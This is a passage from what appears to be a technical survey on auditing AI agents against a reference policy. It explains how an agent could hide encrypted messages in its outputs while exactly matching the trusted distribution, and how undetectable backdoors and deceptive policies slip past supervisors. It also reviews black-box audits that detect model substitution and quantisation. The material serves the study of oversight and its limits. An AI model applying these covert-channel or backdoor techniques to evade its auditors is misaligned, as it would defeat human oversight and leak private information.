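A single status report can therefore never carry more than 1.5 bits, and one verse from a list of 30,000 equally likely verses can't carry more than 14.9. The status report reaches its limit because its probabilities match those of fair coin tosses, which most distributions' probabilities don't. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta et al., 2026) gives the example of one fair bit and an output with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The output has an entropy of 0.918 bits, but the best coupling carries only 0.459. In that coupling, a 0 always produces the common output, and a 1 produces the rare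 one two times out of three.

Encoding several outputs together lets them carry more information per output. In the same example, two outputs can carry 1.394 bits, about three times as much as one output, if the sender knows both secret bits in advance. If the sender learns the second bit only after sending the first output, the maximum is 1.099 bits.

Wang and Moulin proved that, for long texts made of independent symbols, perfectly secure schemes can carry a steady number of bits per symbol, while the rate of earlier schemes fell towards zero as texts got longer. They start with a code that preserves how often each symbol appears but may put the symbols in an order that reveals the scheme. The sender then shuffles the text in a secret order that the receiver also knows. When symbols are independent, all orders of the same symbols are equally likely, so the shuffled text has exactly the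 right distribution.

A deterministic agent cannot send a message through its output, because an output that never varies has zero entropy. If the reference policy always writes A, an agent that matches it exactly must also always write A, whatever secret it holds. Setting the temperature to 0 would therefore prevent hidden messages of this kind if it removed all variation. On a hosted model, however, changes in server load can still vary the output, and an agent could in principle use that variation to send a message.

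Output can also be unpredictable to an auditor without being random. Suppose an assistant reads its user's private calendar and offers a colleague a meeting on Tuesday or Thursday. The assistant may follow a fixed rule, but its choice looks random to an auditor who can't see the calendar. Another assistant could base its choice on a different private fact with the same probabilities, and the auditor would see no change. Pandey and colleagues prove that, for a single message, the distribution of messages determines how much they depend on the private information only if the message or the private information never varies. Otherwise, the dependence can take any value from zero up to the amount carried by a minimum entropy coupling. An agent with matching outputs might therefore reveal less about the private information than the reference policy does.

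Operators can remove the spare entropy instead of searching for a message. Pandey and colleagues propose reducing every message to a standard form of the decision it conveys. If an operator replaced all three wordings of the status report with the same code for "done", the choice of wording could not carry a message, even between parties who share a key.

### Sampling, weights and the reference policy

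The deviating agent in the status-report example can use the same model as the faithful one, with the same weights and probabilities. The two agents then differ only in the sampling step, where software turns the probabilities into a choice. The faithful agent's software uses a fresh random number for this step, while the deviating agent's software uses an encrypted message. Inspecting the model's weights would therefore not reveal the deviation.

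Changing the sampling step doesn't always require a key. Pandey and colleagues describe an agent that reads incident records and sends each one to one of 16 destinations. The records also contain a private bit that is independent of the destination and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each message names the destination and includes one extra bit. The reference policy chooses the extra bit by coin toss, while the deviating agent copies the private bit. Both agents send every incident to the right place, and the true destination, the message and the receiver's action have the same joint distribution under both. But anyone who knows the scheme can read the private bit with certainty from the deviating agent's messages. The bit needs no encryption because the auditor can't predict it. An auditor with trusted access to the private records could compare them with the messages and would soon see that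 the two bits always agree.

A difference can also lie in the weights. Different weights can compute exactly the same probabilities. For example, an engineer can reorder the units in a layer, along with their connections, without changing any output. That difference is harmless, but a difference in weights is more serious if it changes behaviour only in situations that the auditor can't create. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that can detect signs of evaluation. If the evaluator observes only a finite set of situations, two such models can behave identically in all of them and differently elsewhere, so behaviour during the evaluation can't show which model is running. This is exact equivalence only if the auditor can't create the other situations.

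Backdoors planted during training come close to exact equivalence but don't reach it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that gets a loan approved if the application is changed slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program without the backdoor key can find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. But such applications exist, so an auditor with unlimited computing power could find them.

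*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to hide a backdoor from auditors who can read all the weights and have unlimited computing power. The method applies to networks whose first layer multiplies the $n$ input numbers by a fixed random matrix, compressing them to $m$ numbers. An honest trainer draws the matrix at random, while a dishonest trainer draws it together with a secret vector that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. The dishonest trainer can then make the network give nearly the same output for two very different inputs, for example to produce a false match in a security system.

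The total variation distance between the honest and the backdoored models, weights included, is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses its input strongly, this distance is small, and even an auditor who reads every weight does little better than chance. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly equal outputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest trainer can find such pairs in the backdoored model because they know the secret vector. As with the status reports, what the auditor sees has almost the same distribution as in the honest case, but it is correlated with a secret. An honest company could use the same technique and later reveal the vector to prove that it trained the model.

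Sometimes an agent can achieve a hidden goal while following the reference policy exactly, because the policy itself allows it. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019), in *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control*, study a supervisor who gives an agent a policy and then watches which states it passes through. In their example, the supervisor needs the agent to reach an approved state at least 90% of the time, while the agent's hidden goal is to reach a forbidden state at least 10% of the time. One available action leads to the forbidden state one time in ten. If the supervisor prescribes that action, the agent satisfies both the supervisor's requirement and its own goal by obeying. The relative entropy is zero because the agent never deviates from the policy. If the supervisor instead prescribed an action that never leads to the forbidden state, a single visit to that state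 would expose the agent.

Comparing the agent with the reference policy can't reveal a fault that both share. Pandey and colleagues similarly note that they call a sender "honest" only to mean that it is the baseline, and that its ordinary messages may already give away private information.

### What an exact match rules out

Under exact equivalence, any event that the auditor can recognise in a transcript has the same probability under the agent as under the reference policy. If the reference policy deletes a customer's file without asking in one run in 10,000, so does the agent under test. If the transcript shows the day and the customer, the agent also can't limit these deletions to Fridays or to a particular customer unless the reference policy does, because the probabilities of those combinations have to match too.

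In Karabag and colleagues' example, an agent that matches the risky policy reaches the forbidden state 10% of the time. If it raised this to 20% as stealthily as possible, the supervisor would still gain about 0.06 bits of evidence per run, which would add up over many runs.

This suggests a reply to the whole worry: an agent that never visibly acts differently may do no extra harm. For harm that depends only on the transcript, the reply is correct. Let $h(t)$ be the harm that transcript $t$ causes. Then

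$$\sum_t Q(t)\,h(t) = \sum_t P(t)\,h(t),$$

so the agent causes exactly as much harm on average as the reference policy. Someone who reads the status reports and acts only on their content is no worse off if the wording also carries a secret message. For a user worried about bad advice or faulty code, a perfect match with a trusted model is as good as having the trusted model, provided that the harm doesn't depend on anything hidden.

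The argument fails when the harm also depends on something outside the transcript. Suppose a customs agent picks one of 100 containers to inspect each day, and a smuggler ships one container a day. If the choice is truly random, the inspectors have about a 92% chance of opening one of the smuggler's containers within 250 days. A deviating agent instead chooses using a random key it shares with the smuggler. Every container number still comes up with probability 1/100, so an auditor who sees only the numbers finds nothing wrong. But the smuggler knows each day's number in advance and avoids it. The harm comes from the smuggler's ability to predict the choices, not from the choices themselves, all of which the reference policy could have made. The smuggler's actions may still leave evidence of their own.

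The observer can also be the one harmed. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer et al., 2022) describes a system that starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. A decision-maker sees a report of the state and chooses an action, and the reward depends on the state and the action. An attacker falsifies the report every time the system is in the rarer state and half the time when it is in the more common one. The rarer state still appears in 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of the reports, exactly as often as before, but only one report in three is now true, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 1/6. The decision-maker can't detect the attack from the reports and their own actions, although seeing the rewards could reveal it.

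Staying undetectable also limits the attacker. The attacker could have cut the expected reward to 0 by falsifying every report, but the rarer state would then have appeared in two thirds of the reports instead of one third.

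## How precisely must the agent know the reference distribution?

The agent that hides a message in its status reports stays hidden only while its encoder uses the right probabilities. Suppose the operator updates the trusted agent, which now picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The deviating agent still assumes 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its reports follow this estimate, $Q$, instead of the true reference distribution, $P$, and

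$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.5} + 0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.25} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.25} \approx 0 + 0.0789 - 0.0644 = 0.0145 \text{ bits}.$$

The total variation distance is 0.05, so exact equivalence no longer holds. An auditor who sees one report can be right 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, and would need about a thousand reports to be confident.

The same argument applies to any encoder that reproduces an estimate. Even if it reproduces the estimate perfectly, the relative entropy is still $D(P\,\|\,Q)$, which is zero only if the estimate is exactly right. In *Information Forensics and Security*, a review of 25 years of research, Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023) draw the strong conclusion that perfect security is possible only if the sender knows the cover distribution. They add that every practical scheme for hiding messages in digital media is imperfect, because nobody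 knows the exact statistics of photographs or sound recordings.

This is true of encoders that work from a table of probabilities. But an agent can achieve the required exact match without knowing any of the probabilities, by passing on the trusted agent's reports unchanged. The remaining question is whether an agent that knows this little can also hide something.

### Samples instead of probabilities

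*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) assumes a sender who can only draw samples. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues, 2009) describes a simple version that needs at most two draws per hidden bit.

In the status-report example, the agent and its accomplice share a secret table that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the three wordings. They use a new table for every report, filled in by tossing a coin for each wording. To send a bit, the agent draws an ordinary report, for example by running the trusted agent. If the table assigns that wording the bit it wants to send, the agent files the report. Otherwise it draws a second report and files that one, whichever bit the table assigns to it.

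There are two ways for a wording $s$ to end up in the file. Either the first draw is $s$ and has the right bit, or the first draw has the wrong bit and the second draw is $s$. The table is random, so each draw has the right bit half the time, and

$$\Pr[\text{the agent files } s] = \tfrac12 P(s) + \tfrac12 P(s) = P(s).$$

The match is exact for any message and any reference distribution, and the agent never learns what the distribution is.

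The accomplice will misread some bits. The probability of reading a bit correctly is 1/2 plus a quarter of the probability that two draws differ. With the new proportions, two reports differ 62% of the time, so the accomplice reads only 65.5% of bits correctly. Even with long texts that almost never repeat, a quarter of the bits are wrong. The sender can fix this with an error-correcting code, but the code makes the message about five times as long (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008, *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*).

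Redrawing until the bit is right destroys the exact match. If the agent gave up only when no wording had the right bit, the share of As would fall from 50% to about 42%. Whenever the table gave A the wrong bit and another wording the right one, the agent would never file an A, and the extra As it filed at other times wouldn't make up for the loss. The prisoners with the Bible verses could redraw as often as they liked because they had divided their list into halves of exactly equal probability, which required knowing the list.

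A table for three wordings needs three secret coin tosses per report. A table of all possible emails would be far too large to share. Kiayias and colleagues replace it with a function that both parties compute from a much shorter key. The output then differs from the reference distribution by a small margin that the two parties can choose in advance. Hopper and colleagues use pseudorandom functions, which leave a difference that only an auditor with enormous computing power could exploit.

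In the 2009 version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford show that the ability to draw samples is also necessary. If the match is exact, anyone who runs the hiding agent on random messages gets outputs that follow the reference distribution, so the agent is itself a sampler. An agent must therefore be able to behave normally, but it doesn't need a description of normal behaviour.

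As with the Bible verses, hiding many bits in one output takes many samples. Dedić and colleagues prove that any secure and reliable scheme that uses only samples needs on the order of $2^w$ draws to hide $w$ bits in one output. The sender can't safely write a text that it hasn't drawn, because the reference policy might never produce that text. For 20 bits, the bound comes to about 190,000 draws. An agent that can sample one word at a time needs far fewer, since it can hide one bit in each of 20 words with at most 40 draws, before allowing for errors.

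### Samples that ignore the history

Each draw must also fit everything that came before it. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford give the example of network packets, which carry consecutive sequence numbers. A sender who drew each packet separately and kept only those with odd numbers would be caught at once.

*Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling* (Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich, 2006) studies senders whose sampler reads only the last few documents. Such a sender is safe only if nobody can feasibly distinguish the real distribution from one with equally short memory. In the paper's most extreme case, every document contains a random number and a digital signature that covers this number and a fixed quantity of earlier ones. A sampler that reads one document too few signs the wrong numbers. Anyone can check the signatures with a public key, so an auditor catches almost every attempt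 to hide a message.

An AI agent could make the same mistake if its encoder worked from a shortened conversation. Suppose the customer gives a ticket number in the first message, and the reference policy repeats it only when it closes the conversation. An encoder that samples from the last ten messages can get the number right in a short conversation. In a longer one, the last ten messages no longer include the first by the time the conversation closes, so the encoder produces a made-up number.

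Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich also remarked that nobody knew of a naturally occurring distribution that could be sampled repeatedly from the same history. A person can't easily write several independent emails in reply to the same message. Computer programs could produce repeatable random output, but in 2006 such output would have looked suspicious. Language models have removed both obstacles, because they can continue the same conversation any number of times and machine-written text is now ordinary.

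### Equally likely orders

An agent can do better than random tables if it knows some symmetry of the reference distribution. The simplest scheme, from Ryabko and Ryabko's *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems*, adapts John von Neumann's trick for getting fair coin tosses from a biased coin.

Suppose a relay passes on reports from the trusted agent and has received two of them, B and then C. The trusted agent chooses each report independently, so it was equally likely to write C and then B, whatever the probabilities of B and C are. The relay can therefore hide a bit in the order, sending the two reports alphabetically for a 0 and in reverse for a 1. If the reports are the same, it passes them on unchanged and hides nothing. As long as the hidden bits are encrypted, and so look like coin tosses, every pair keeps its ordinary probability, and the accomplice still reads the bits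 without error.

The number of hidden bits per report is half the chance that two reports differ,

$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_s P(s)^2\Big),$$

or 0.31 bits with the new proportions. Longer blocks carry more, because three different reports already have six possible orders. As the blocks grow, the rate approaches the entropy of the reports, which is about 1.49 bits here, so the relay loses almost nothing by not knowing the distribution. It does have to hold a whole block of reports before it sends the first one. An agent that must file each report before it sees the next can't use this method.

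The relay needs a secret key only to encrypt the message, not to hide it. The auditor can read the order of each pair as easily as the accomplice can, but the resulting bits look the same as those from a relay that hides nothing.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) extends the method to sources with memory. Suppose each report depends only on the one before it. The sequences ABACA and ACABA start and end with the same wording, and each contains the steps A to B, B to A, A to C and C to A exactly once. They therefore have the same probability, whatever the probabilities of the individual steps. If each report depends on the previous $k$, the sender may swap any two blocks that have the same first $k$ reports, the same last $k$ reports, and the same number of occurrences of each run of $k+1$ reports. The sender needs to know only an upper limit on $k$.

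If that limit is too low, a single swap can expose the relay. Suppose the reference policy always cycles through A, B, A, C. The report after each A depends on the report before it, so the policy has a memory of two steps. A relay designed for a memory of one step might turn ABACA into ACABA. The next report in the original sequence is B, so the file then contains BAB, which the reference policy never produces.

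### Estimates

Without a symmetry, the agent can estimate the distribution from observed outputs. For a choice among three wordings, an estimate based on $n$ independent reports leaves an average relative entropy of about $1.44/n$ bits per report. After 1,000 reports, this is about 0.0014 bits, a tenth of the mismatch left by the outdated proportions. The average relative entropy shrinks as the agent observes more reports, but it doesn't reach zero.

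Cachin's universal scheme for unknown distributions has the same weakness. Ryabko and Ryabko explain in their two papers that its output approaches the reference distribution only as the blocks of text grow longer. No single block length is good enough for every distribution, and the memory the scheme needs grows exponentially with block length.

Counting also doesn't work for ordinary prose. Unlike a status report with three possible wordings, most pages of text occur only once, so an observer never sees the same preceding text often enough to count what follows it.

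### Why the shortcuts do not work for every source

Symmetries can also be missing altogether. Suppose we cross out a random half of all strings of $n$ zeros and ones, and the reference policy picks one of the remaining strings uniformly at random. Its output has $n-1$ bits of entropy, but an encoder can't use them to carry a message without a list of the permitted strings. It must replace one permitted string with another, and nothing in the first string shows which others are permitted. The list takes about $2^n$ bits to store, which is far too much for any computer even when the strings have only 100 symbols.

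Ryabko and Ryabko prove a formal version of this in the 2008 paper. For such sources, a perfectly secure scheme that hides a fixed fraction of a bit per symbol needs a program whose length grows exponentially with $n$. The theorem concerns encoders that receive a single text and alter it. An encoder that can draw more complete texts doesn't need the list, but by the bound of Dedić and colleagues, it then needs an exponential number of draws.

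Ryabko and Ryabko think it likely that natural language and photographs are sources of this kind, which would explain why it's so hard to hide a message in a given text without making the text sound odd. They haven't proved this, and language models limit what would follow from it. A language model is a program of fixed size that gives the probability of every next token after any history. A complete description of the reference distribution therefore fits on a disk if the reference policy is a language model, but no such description exists if the reference is human writing.

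### An agent's own probabilities and someone else's

If the reference policy is the agent's own model with the same settings, and the agent's sampling software hides the message, then the agent already has the exact distribution and does not need to estimate it.

The auditor may have a different reference in mind, however. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, separate the two problems with the triangle inequality. Let $R$ be the distribution that the auditor expects, $M$ the distribution of the agent's own model, and $S$ the distribution of the text with hidden messages. Then

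$$\mathrm{TV}(R,S) \le \mathrm{TV}(R,M) + \mathrm{TV}(M,S).$$

Research on hiding messages in model output focuses on the last term, and several schemes reduce it to zero. The text is then exactly as suspicious as the model's ordinary output. But if the auditor expects text from an older version of the model, from the model under a different system prompt, or from a human employee, the first term remains, and no encoding scheme can remove it.

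Even a small change in settings produces a mismatch. If the probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 at a temperature of 1, they become about 0.459, 0.333, 0.139 and 0.069 at 0.9. An agent that runs at 0.9 when the auditor expects 1 gives the auditor about 0.0024 bits of evidence with this token. If all tokens were like it, a 1,000-token text would give 2.4 bits, with or without a hidden message. To avoid this, the agent needs to know the reference policy's settings.

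### Ambiguous tokens

Practical schemes also have to handle the difference between tokens and text. In an example from *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography*, the sender's model produces the token "any" followed by the token "thing", and the sender transmits the text "anything". Because "anything" is also in the vocabulary, the receiver's software may read it as a single token and recover the wrong bits. All later probabilities depend on the tokens so far, so one misread token can corrupt the rest of the message, and an error-correcting code alone doesn't solve the problem.

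This failure hurts the accomplice but doesn't help the auditor, because if the tokens have exactly the right distribution, so does the text made from them, whether or not anyone can decode it.

Some of the proposed repairs help the auditor. One removes every candidate token that is a prefix of another candidate, so the agent can't choose "any" whenever "anything" is also a candidate. If the reference policy chooses "any" 2% of the time at that point, the agent's probabilities for the other tokens are all slightly too high, and phrases such as "any time" may disappear from its writing. An auditor who knows the rule can look for these gaps.

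The paper's own solution, SyncPool, keeps every token. It groups tokens that could be mistaken for one another into a pool, and the hidden message selects only the pool. A pseudorandom generator shared by the sender and receiver then selects a token from that pool in proportion to the original probabilities. Each token keeps its probability, and the receiver can repeat the selection. The choice within a pool carries no message, so the sender gives up some capacity for reliable decoding.

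### Rounding

Rounding by computers can also prevent an exact match. Yan and Murawaki examine a scheme that treats a 16-bit message as a whole number between 0 and 65,535. Each token gets an interval of this range proportional to its probability, and the agent picks the token whose interval contains the message. A token with probability 0.65 gets the interval from 0 to 42,598.4, which contains 42,599 whole numbers. The agent therefore picks it with probability 42,599/65,536, or about 0.650009.

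This error alone is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits, but each token narrows the range for the next one. Once only ten whole numbers remain, every probability has to be a multiple of one tenth. If rounding changes 0.65 to 0.7, the mismatch for that single token is about 0.008 bits, more than half the mismatch in the status reports.

Yan and Murawaki address this by shifting the message number by a new pseudorandom amount before each token, wrapping around at the ends of the range. The shifted number is then equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, including between whole numbers, so each token gets its exact probability. The receiver knows the shifts and can undo them. The proof treats each shift as a random real number, but software picks it from a finite set of values, so some rounding remains, though much less than without the shifts.

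Ordinary sampling also involves rounding. Software that picks tokens with a 32-bit random number can't give any token a probability of exactly 0.65. The auditor should therefore compare the agent with the distribution this software actually produces, rounding included. An agent that controls the sampling step can match that distribution exactly by feeding the same software 32 encrypted message bits in place of each random number. If the encryption uses a fresh one-time pad every time, those bits have exactly the same distribution as the random bits they replace, and every later step is unchanged, so the agent doesn't need to know any of the probabilities.

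The accomplice, by contrast, needs to know the probabilities accurately. To recover the message, they recompute the model's probabilities and work out which bits would have led to the chosen token. If their hardware or the server load produces slightly different numbers, they may misread some bits.

### When the auditor has no reference

The theory assumes that the auditor knows the exact reference distribution. In practice, the agent may have better information about it than the auditor, as is often the case with reasoning traces, the intermediate text that many models write before they answer.

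To test whether such a trace carries a hidden message, an auditor would ideally compare it with traces from a model that reasons the same way and is known to hide nothing. Usually no such model exists, because only the suspect model writes in quite this style. An older model has different habits and abilities, so its traces will differ even if neither model hides anything. Human reasoning differs even more. The auditor can measure the relative entropy between any two of these sources, but can't tell how much of it comes from hidden messages.

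In the status report example, suppose the auditor knows only that a faithful agent would use either the old proportions of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 or the new ones of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A deviating agent working from an outdated estimate produces the old proportions, so any test flags it exactly as often as it would flag a faithful agent that still used them. If the auditor limits the false alarm rate to 1% under both possibilities, the detection rate is also at most 1%, no matter how many reports they collect. An auditor who knew that a faithful agent would use the new proportions could have detected the deviation.

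The agent only has to match one of the distributions that the auditor can't rule out, so it doesn't need to know which one is right. For reasoning traces, that set may be so large that an auditor learns more from what a trace enables its reader to do than from its wording.

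## What can outputs reveal when the match is only close?

An agent that files its reports in outdated proportions gives the auditor 0.0145 bits of evidence per report, the mismatch calculated above for an encoder that missed an update. One report at that rate is almost worthless. But relative entropy adds up over independent outputs, so $n$ reports carry $n$ times as much, and Cachin's bound becomes

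$$d(\alpha,\beta) \le n\,D(P\,\|\,Q).$$

Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. Then

$$d(0.05,\,0.05) = 0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.95} + 0.95\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 3.82 \text{ bits}.$$

Dividing this by 0.0145 gives a little over 263, so the auditor needs at least 264 reports.

No test can reach these error rates with fewer than 264 reports, and even 264 are not enough. The best test here compares the Bs with the Cs and ignores the As, which both agents write half the time. After 264 reports, it still mistakes each agent for the other about 12% of the time. It takes about 530 reports to bring both error rates down to 5%, and about 1,000 to bring them close to 1%.

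An auditor who doesn't know in advance how the agent will deviate needs even more samples, because a test that covers every possible change picks up more noise. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many requests are needed for an audit that tallies a hosted model's answers to 12 fixed prompts. When comparing six providers at once, the audit needs 1,908 requests per provider to detect an average difference of 0.0144 bits 90% of the time, and 180 to detect a difference ten times as large.

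Halving an error in the proportions means it takes about four times as many reports to detect, because relative entropy grows with the square of a small difference. If the agent's shares of B and C were off by 2.5 percentage points instead of five, the mismatch would fall to about 0.0037 bits, and the minimum would rise to about 1,040 reports.

### The square root law

The same square relationship limits how much an imperfect encoder can hide. Suppose the agent and its accomplice share a key that selects some of the reports at random. The agent hides its message in those reports, at 1.5 bits each, using the outdated proportions, and writes the rest as the trusted agent would. If it uses a tenth of the reports, its overall proportions are off by half a percentage point, and each report provides about a hundredth as much evidence of the hidden message as it would if the agent used them all.

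| Reports filed | Reports used for the message | Hidden bits | Total evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 1.50 |

Each row yields about 1.5 bits of evidence, so the agent's risk of exposure is roughly the same in every row. With that much evidence, a test with equal error rates is wrong at least 17% of the time. Each time the number of reports grows a hundredfold, the hidden message grows only tenfold. If the agent had used all 10,000 reports in the second row, it would have hidden 15,000 bits, but the 145 bits of evidence would almost certainly have exposed it.

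This is the square root law of steganography. Barni and colleagues state that a sender who hides data imperfectly in $n$ images must keep the total payload proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, or the warden will almost certainly catch them. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) illustrates that a sender with four times as many places to hide data can hide only twice as much at the same risk. The constant depends on the scheme. For the status reports, the limit is about $15\sqrt{n}$ bits.

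Some versions of the law allow slightly more. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender can safely alter about $\sqrt{n}$ of $n$ symbols and hide a message of about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ bits, with the extra factor arising because the receiver's channel has no noise. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) notes that proofs of the law rest on fairly restrictive assumptions, and that in other models the message can grow in proportion to $n$. The perfectly secure codes of Wang and Moulin achieve this growth because an exact match leaves no evidence to accumulate.

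An agent can also exceed the law's limit by learning. The table assumes that the encoder's error stays the same however long the agent operates. Suppose instead that the agent first observes 10,000 of the trusted agent's reports, updates its estimate, and then hides data in each of the next 10,000. An estimate from that many reports leaves about 0.000144 bits of mismatch per report on average, or 1.44 bits in total. The agent hides nearly 15,000 bits at about the same risk as the table gives for 1,500. An auditor can therefore use the law to limit the size of a hidden message only if they know that the encoder's error is fixed.

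### Turning text into something countable

Answers are easy to tally when there are only three possible wordings, but ordinary text allows far too many. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows more than $10^{255}$ different answers of 50 tokens. Two samples of a few hundred answers may have none in common. Practical audits therefore reduce each answer to something simpler, which always discards some evidence.

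In 2024, Gao and colleagues compared answers position by position. Their auditor asks the hosted model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, about ten times each, and collects the same number of continuations from a trusted copy. The test measures how often two continuations of a snippet have the same token in the same position. If continuations from the same source agree more often than those from different sources, the distributions probably differ.

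This measure depends only on how often each token appears at each position. It can be zero even when the distributions differ, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it would miss the agent that cycles through the wordings A, B, A, C. Other measures are zero only when the distributions are equal. The simplest counts exact duplicates, and is of little use when a sample contains none.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, test whether a hosted model is the one advertised. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights and runs it locally. For each of 100 prompts taken from real conversations, the auditor gets one answer from the hosted model and 100 from the local copy. Each answer gets a single score, which reflects how far down the local model's ranking of likely next tokens the answer's tokens tend to lie. If the hosted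 model is the advertised one, its score is equally likely to fall at any position among the local scores. Over 100 prompts these positions should spread out evenly, and a cluster at one end suggests a different model. The auditor never repeats a prompt, so the provider would struggle to recognise the audit.

Three audits from 2026 avoid long text by asking questions with short answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten requests, such as naming a random animal or city, in four languages. When asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, one Qwen model said 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Wu and colleagues sent each of 12 prompts asking for a digit 50 times and compared the tallies with the exact token probabilities that the model's developer reports. Miao and colleagues repeated five multiple-choice prompts, tested each prompt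 separately, and combined the results so that one very revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones.

| Audit | Requests to the hosted model | Deviations it detected | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 250 | Quantisation, watermarks, fine-tuning, other models | Weak on 16-bit copies; sensitive to formatting |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | 4-bit copies, fine-tuning, hidden instructions, other models | Misses most 8-bit copies; needs the weights |
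| Bruckner, July 2026 | 120 to 600 | Other models | Providers of the same model can differ widely |
| Wu and colleagues, August 2026 | 600 | Differences at all six outside providers | Can't identify the cause |
| Miao and colleagues, October 2026 | 250 | Other models, including close relatives | Changed settings also trigger it |

### Swapped, compressed and retrained models

A completely different model is the easiest deviation to catch. The 2024 test detected every such swap except for some pairs within the Llama family, which it caught only about three-quarters of the time. Miao and colleagues tested all 240 pairings of an advertised model and a substitute among 16 models, and every substitute was clearly distinguishable from honest service on average. In simulations, five answers to each of their five prompts identified the right substitute among the 15 candidates 98% of the time.

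Bruckner's error rates are higher, partly because he sets a single threshold for all 165 models. At the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, both occur 7.3% of the time. This equal error rate uses all 40 combinations of question and language, with 15 answers per combination for most models. With only eight combinations, or about 120 answers, the rate rises to 10.6%. Some of the remaining errors may not be errors. One vendor's supposedly in-house flagship answered so much like an open Qwen model that the distance between them was typical of two samples from the same model. If the weights are the same, accepting one for the other is correct, but the census counts it as a miss.

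Quantisation is harder to detect. It stores a model's weights with fewer bits per number, which makes the model cheaper to run and changes its probabilities slightly. Zhu and colleagues sent a varying share of requests to quantised copies of three small models and averaged their test's detection rate as that share rose from 0% to 100%. A test with no power would score 0.05, because it would flag 5% of faithful models. Their test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 on 4-bit copies. On 8-bit copies, it scored 0.049 for two of the models, no better than chance, and 0.13 for the third.

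Gao and colleagues detected 8-bit copies under easier conditions, with more requests, longer answers, a higher temperature and no honest answers mixed in. Even then, their test had much less power against 16-bit copies of a 32-bit model. Whether an audit can detect quantisation depends as much on these conditions as on the statistic it uses.

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, leaves clearer traces. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples for one pass, and their test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Zhu and colleagues detected training on 500 examples within the first pass. Their test also readily detected hidden instructions designed to switch off a model's safety training.

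In a live audit, Wu and colleagues compared six outside providers of a DeepSeek model with the developer's own service. The control, a second set of answers from the developer, showed no difference. The six providers differed from the developer's service by 0.17 to 0.82 bits per answer, and the audit rejected all of them. The provider with the smallest difference declares that it uses 8-bit weights. The others declare nothing, so the result can't show whether they run different weights, lower precision or different software.

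The size of the difference also did not predict how well the model worked. The provider that differed by 0.82 bits completed 45 of 89 command-line tasks, compared with 48 for the developer's service, and another rejected provider completed 53. This kind of audit tests whether outputs follow the reference distribution, but it doesn't measure whether a departure does any harm.

### Substituting only some requests

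A dishonest provider can send most requests to the advertised model and only a few to a cheaper one. If the two models give the same answers in different proportions, this makes the substitution much harder to detect. When the agent that overuses C writes every report, the bound requires at least 16 reports for 5% error rates. If it writes one report in ten and the trusted agent writes the rest, the mismatch falls from 0.25 bits to about 0.0026, and the minimum rises to 1,457 reports.

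The provider gains much less if the substitute writes things that the advertised model never would. Suppose the substitute always uses a fourth wording that the advertised model never uses. A single such report proves the substitution. If the substitute writes one report in ten, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing one of its reports within 29 reports. If it writes one in a hundred, the auditor needs 299 reports for the same chance. The number of reports needed now grows in inverse proportion to the share of substituted answers, rather than to the square of that share as before.

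Zhang and colleagues designed their audit around such telltale answers. It asks for random numbers or strings, and uses a trial run on known models to calculate how many requests the real audit will need. When the substitute wrote 30% of the answers, the audit detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. These figures cover only pairs of models that the trial run had shown were different enough to tell apart.

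Estimating the share of substituted answers takes more data. When Miao and colleagues simulated rerouting half the requests, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and three with 200. Halving the error takes four times the data, so a provider who substitutes one answer in a hundred is hard to distinguish from one who substitutes none.

### Honest differences between providers

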